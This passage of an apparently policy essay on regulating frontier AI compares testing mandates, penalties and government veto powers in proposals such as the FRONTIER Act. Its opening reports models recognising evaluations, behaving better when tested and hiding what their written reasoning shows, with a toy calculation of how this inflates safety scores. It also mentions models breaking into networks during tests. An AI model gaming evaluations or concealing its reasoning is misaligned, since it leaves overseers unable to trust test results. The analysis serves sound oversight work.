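Tar ratings failed because the dose measured by the machine differed from the dose smokers got. AI models could likewise behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, without anyone designing them to, if they learn to tell the two apart. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, recorded more signs than before that the model recognised evaluations. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Testers who read that reasoning to find out why a model behaved well are losing some of their evidence.

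A simple model shows what this could do to a published score. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tester then measures

(1 − *r*) × *m*

If models behaved perfectly in every test they recognised, an older model that otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises half of its tests would score 5%. A newer one that otherwise misbehaves 12% of the time but recognises 90% of its tests would score 1.2%. A published table would show the newer model as about four times safer, although it is slightly more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and real models are unlikely to be so consistent, but even a weaker version of this effect could reverse a ranking.

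Bad results remain informative even if a model can hold back during tests. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. A regulator can therefore demand a repair after a bad result with more confidence than it can approve a release after a good one. A veto would not remove this limit, because a model that recognises its tests would pass a licensing examination as easily as a voluntary one.

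The best check on crash-test scores was Kahane's comparison with real deaths. The equivalent for AI would compare test scores with how models behave for customers and inside the developer's own company. Developers hold the records of that behaviour. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company now monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and that the law should require developers to watch for misaligned behaviour. An outside tester would need access to these monitoring logs to find out whether test scores predict how models behave in use. If models reveal less in their written reasoning, the logs will also have to record their actions.

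### Designing a mandate

OpenAI proposes a simpler trigger for testing than the EPA's test rules use. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate all of the most capable models before public release, without an official first having to show that a model might be dangerous.

The weakness of OpenAI's plan is the deadline. If CAISI doesn't finish its evaluation in time, for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), reviewing the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the requirement therefore binds developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI can complete 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 20 models, they may release eight without a result. A developer that expects a bad result then has a reason to submit its model in a busy month.

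Securities law has a better version of the same rule, because officials can hold up an incomplete filing past its twenty-day deadline. An AI law could likewise start the clock only once the developer has provided full access, and stop it if access fails. It could also require a public notice whenever a model goes on sale untested.

**Coverage.** New York's employers could decide for themselves that the hiring law didn't apply to them, so a mandate needs thresholds that outsiders can check. The FRONTIER Act's basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill also counts later modifications, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a developer could not stop just below the threshold and finish the model afterwards. It counts affiliated companies' spending too, which makes it harder for a firm to escape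 the stricter duties by splitting up.

Those stricter duties apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing on sale would be exempt, however dangerous the model it was using internally. Anthropic's June framework (2026) avoids this by covering developers with either high revenue or high research spending. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, which would call for a threshold based on what a model can do.

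**Choosing and paying the tester.** Car insurers paid for IIHS's crash tests, while tobacco companies ran the laboratory that tested their own cigarettes. Most AI proposals fall between these two arrangements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. In support of an earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. However, they also depend more on their clients, and in New York some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

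Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. Random assignment addresses the risk that developers will shop for a lenient evaluator. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be more independent than a new private industry and quicker to set up. The UK AI Security Institute's record makes this plausible, but Congress would have to fund the testers every year, and it has kept the Chemical Safety Board small.

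If a developer may remove confidential facts from a report, someone else has to check what it removed, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic now proposes that someone who reads the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has read the full one. Its evaluator would read the full version and say publicly whether the cuts were appropriate. Khan also proposes filing that version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. Both proposals would make it harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and they would do so without revealing jailbreaks to criminals.

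The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer the NTSB, which would be too slow for an AI model that its developer may replace within two months. OpenAI's plan would have developers publish CAISI's findings and how they responded to them. A law could require that response before release, when a fix would still protect the first customers.

Incident reporting rules should also cover near misses. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report four kinds of incident, three of them even if no harm occurs. The bill's sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in their earlier draft to 72 hours. Lehane wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems a model has broken into during development or testing. That rule would have applied to the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, which fell outside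 the main state definitions.

**Changing the tests.** IIHS could toughen its crash tests whenever it chose, while the FTC never managed to replace the tar test. AI tests stop being useful sooner than either, so a statute should name the risks to examine and let the testing body choose the tests. However, Khan notes that an agency must normally invite comments and give reasons when it revises binding requirements, and that this process helps protect it from capture by the firms it regulates. An agency could follow that process for the binding requirements and still change individual test questions freely. It would have to keep those questions secret in any case, or developers would train on them.

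Penalties should be large enough that a developer loses more by avoiding a test than by failing it. New York's hiring law probably did not ensure this. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. That is 7.3% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 0.7% for one with $50 billion. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue, which would keep the threat credible for the largest firms.

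### What the proposals would let governments do

The proposals agree on testing much more than on what should follow a bad result.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | Recommend changes |
| Senator Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Government and third parties | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Developers and licensed verifiers | Suspend or restrict it for limited periods |
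| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers and independent evaluators | Seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use |
| Senate draft, reported in September 2026 | Disputed | Block its release |
| EU AI Act | Developers and the EU's AI Office | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write AI safety standards and wants testing to continue after models are released. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security officials might test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide said enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, but left the details for later negotiations.

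The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue a provisional suspension order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unlike the EPA in the asbestos case, the Secretary would not have to show that no milder rule would work, but "imminent" is still a demanding standard for a danger that nobody has seen before.

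The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The sponsors' November revision would let officials issue corrective orders, which demand the repair of a named fault while the model stays available. Such an order suits a broken safeguard better than a suspension does, as the FAA's directives on fuel tanks suited faulty aircraft. The outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, also contains emergency authority. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action and would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

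The Senate draft would have created something closer to the FDA's power over new drugs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design against catastrophic risks and the government could block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government or who would run the tests, and they had published no text when the talks stalled.

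Articles 92 and 93 of the European Union's AI Act let the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do it. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026, as the start of these enforcement powers. It does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

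### The case for stopping at tests and disclosure

OpenAI's blueprint would leave every release decision with the developer. OpenAI argues that CAISI must first build expertise and credibility, and should take on new duties gradually. Caution about the science is warranted. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. Both are among the main dangers the blueprint addresses.

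Inaccurate tests matter more when they can block a product. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. Among 50 models, it will on average flag 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about 84% of its alarms are false. If a false alarm leads only to a recommendation, the developer can explain the mistake and carry on, but if each one leads to a block that costs $500 million, false alarms cost about $2.5 billion for every 50 models.

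Whether that is too much depends on the harm, and people who disagree about a veto often have different harms in mind. The blocks are worth their cost if each dangerous model would otherwise cause more than about $2.7 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion, so a veto based on this test would cost more than it saved for the smallest catastrophes the Act covers, but would clearly be worth the cost if it prevented a pandemic.

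The June order against Anthropic shows the harm done by delay and poor procedure. Officials cited an undisclosed security concern, later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding, and negotiated in private for 18 days before lifting the last restrictions. The senators who wrote to the administration warn that customers who cannot predict such orders may turn to Chinese models. They report that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though other news could have contributed.

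The senators ask for public standards, a chance to present technical evidence, and a right of appeal, rather than concluding that the government should be powerless. Their letter also weakens the argument for requiring only disclosure, because it shows that the federal government can already take a model offline under export law. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Giving officials an explicit veto might therefore limit the power they already have to block developers' models.

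Other objections would apply even to a well-run veto. Adam Thierer, a longstanding critic of AI regulation, suggests that control over releases could violate the First Amendment, because American courts are hostile to officials who decide in advance what people may publish. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has argued that giving regulators early access and an advisory role could be better than giving them a veto. Early access would help defenders prepare for a model that can hack, but if they needed more time, they would have to rely on the developer to delay the release.

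Capture is a risk under any of these schemes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* raises the same worry about OpenAI's milder plan, since large laboratories already do most of what it would require and smaller ones would have to build a department to comply. High thresholds spare most small companies, but a growing one would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Denying a regulator a veto doesn't prevent capture either, since the FTC could not ban cigarettes and the industry still ended up running the test.

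### The case for a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported state transparency laws but that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". If a released model could help someone start an epidemic, a bad score published the following month or a lawsuit would come too late.

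Courts also cannot take more from a developer than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could remove the danger for $200 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the repair is worth making. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. If its managers cared only about money, they would release the model unrepaired, even if every test result were public and every victim sued. Only an outside order, or a penalty imposed before the harm occurs, would get them to make the repair.

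Competition discourages restraint, because a developer that held back a faulty model for a year might lose its customers to a rival whose model had the same fault. A rule that stopped both would remove that disadvantage, at least between companies under the same government. OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. It openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but in June 2026 it opposed giving CAISI the power to block them. By September, Lehane was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, though he did not say that a government should enforce them against a company that disagreed.

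OpenAI already has an internal veto, because the nonprofit that controls it has a safety committee that can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had delayed some releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). That is evidence that internal checks sometimes work, but outsiders usually can't see what such a committee decided, and a competitor may not have one.

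A veto over releases would not have prevented the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because they happened during tests. To prevent such harm, a law has to cover unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would do so, but a power modelled on the 1938 drug law would not, because it applies only once a firm asks permission to sell. An American order also cannot recall a foreign model whose weights are already public.

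### Consequences fixed in advance

Between advice and an open-ended veto lies a rule that attaches a known consequence to a known finding. Anthropic sets out a version in which the agency may act only on listed violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required assessment.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
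4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests, as an option for policymakers, requiring the agency to sue for these remedies. In an emergency, the agency could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

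The first three items would fix problems that weakened earlier regimes. A developer that gave its tester too little time could not release its next model, whereas New York employers who skipped an audit had little to fear. Officials could see that a report was missing without a theory of how dangerous AI is. This makes the middle course attractive while the science is immature, and it could win support from people who distrust regulators' judgement about risk.

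The fourth item is harder because assessors have a reason to avoid finding significant risk when that finding can stop a product. Federal agencies similarly have a reason to write environmental assessments that predict no serious harm. A private evaluator who hopes for more work may soften a conclusion that would cost the developer billions. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a pooled fund would reduce that pressure.

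Limiting the agency to listed violations also leaves gaps, because it may not act on its own view of the risk. If the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both miss a danger, officials who spot it can do nothing. The FDA could pursue the makers of Elixir Sulfanilamide only because they had used the wrong word on the label. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting the Secretary make an independent finding, and instead limits how long a provisional order can last. But the 45-day limit is more than twice as long as the suspension in June, and about as long as the gap between OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and its launch of GPT-6.2. Even a provisional order could therefore last for most of a model's time as the company's newest product.
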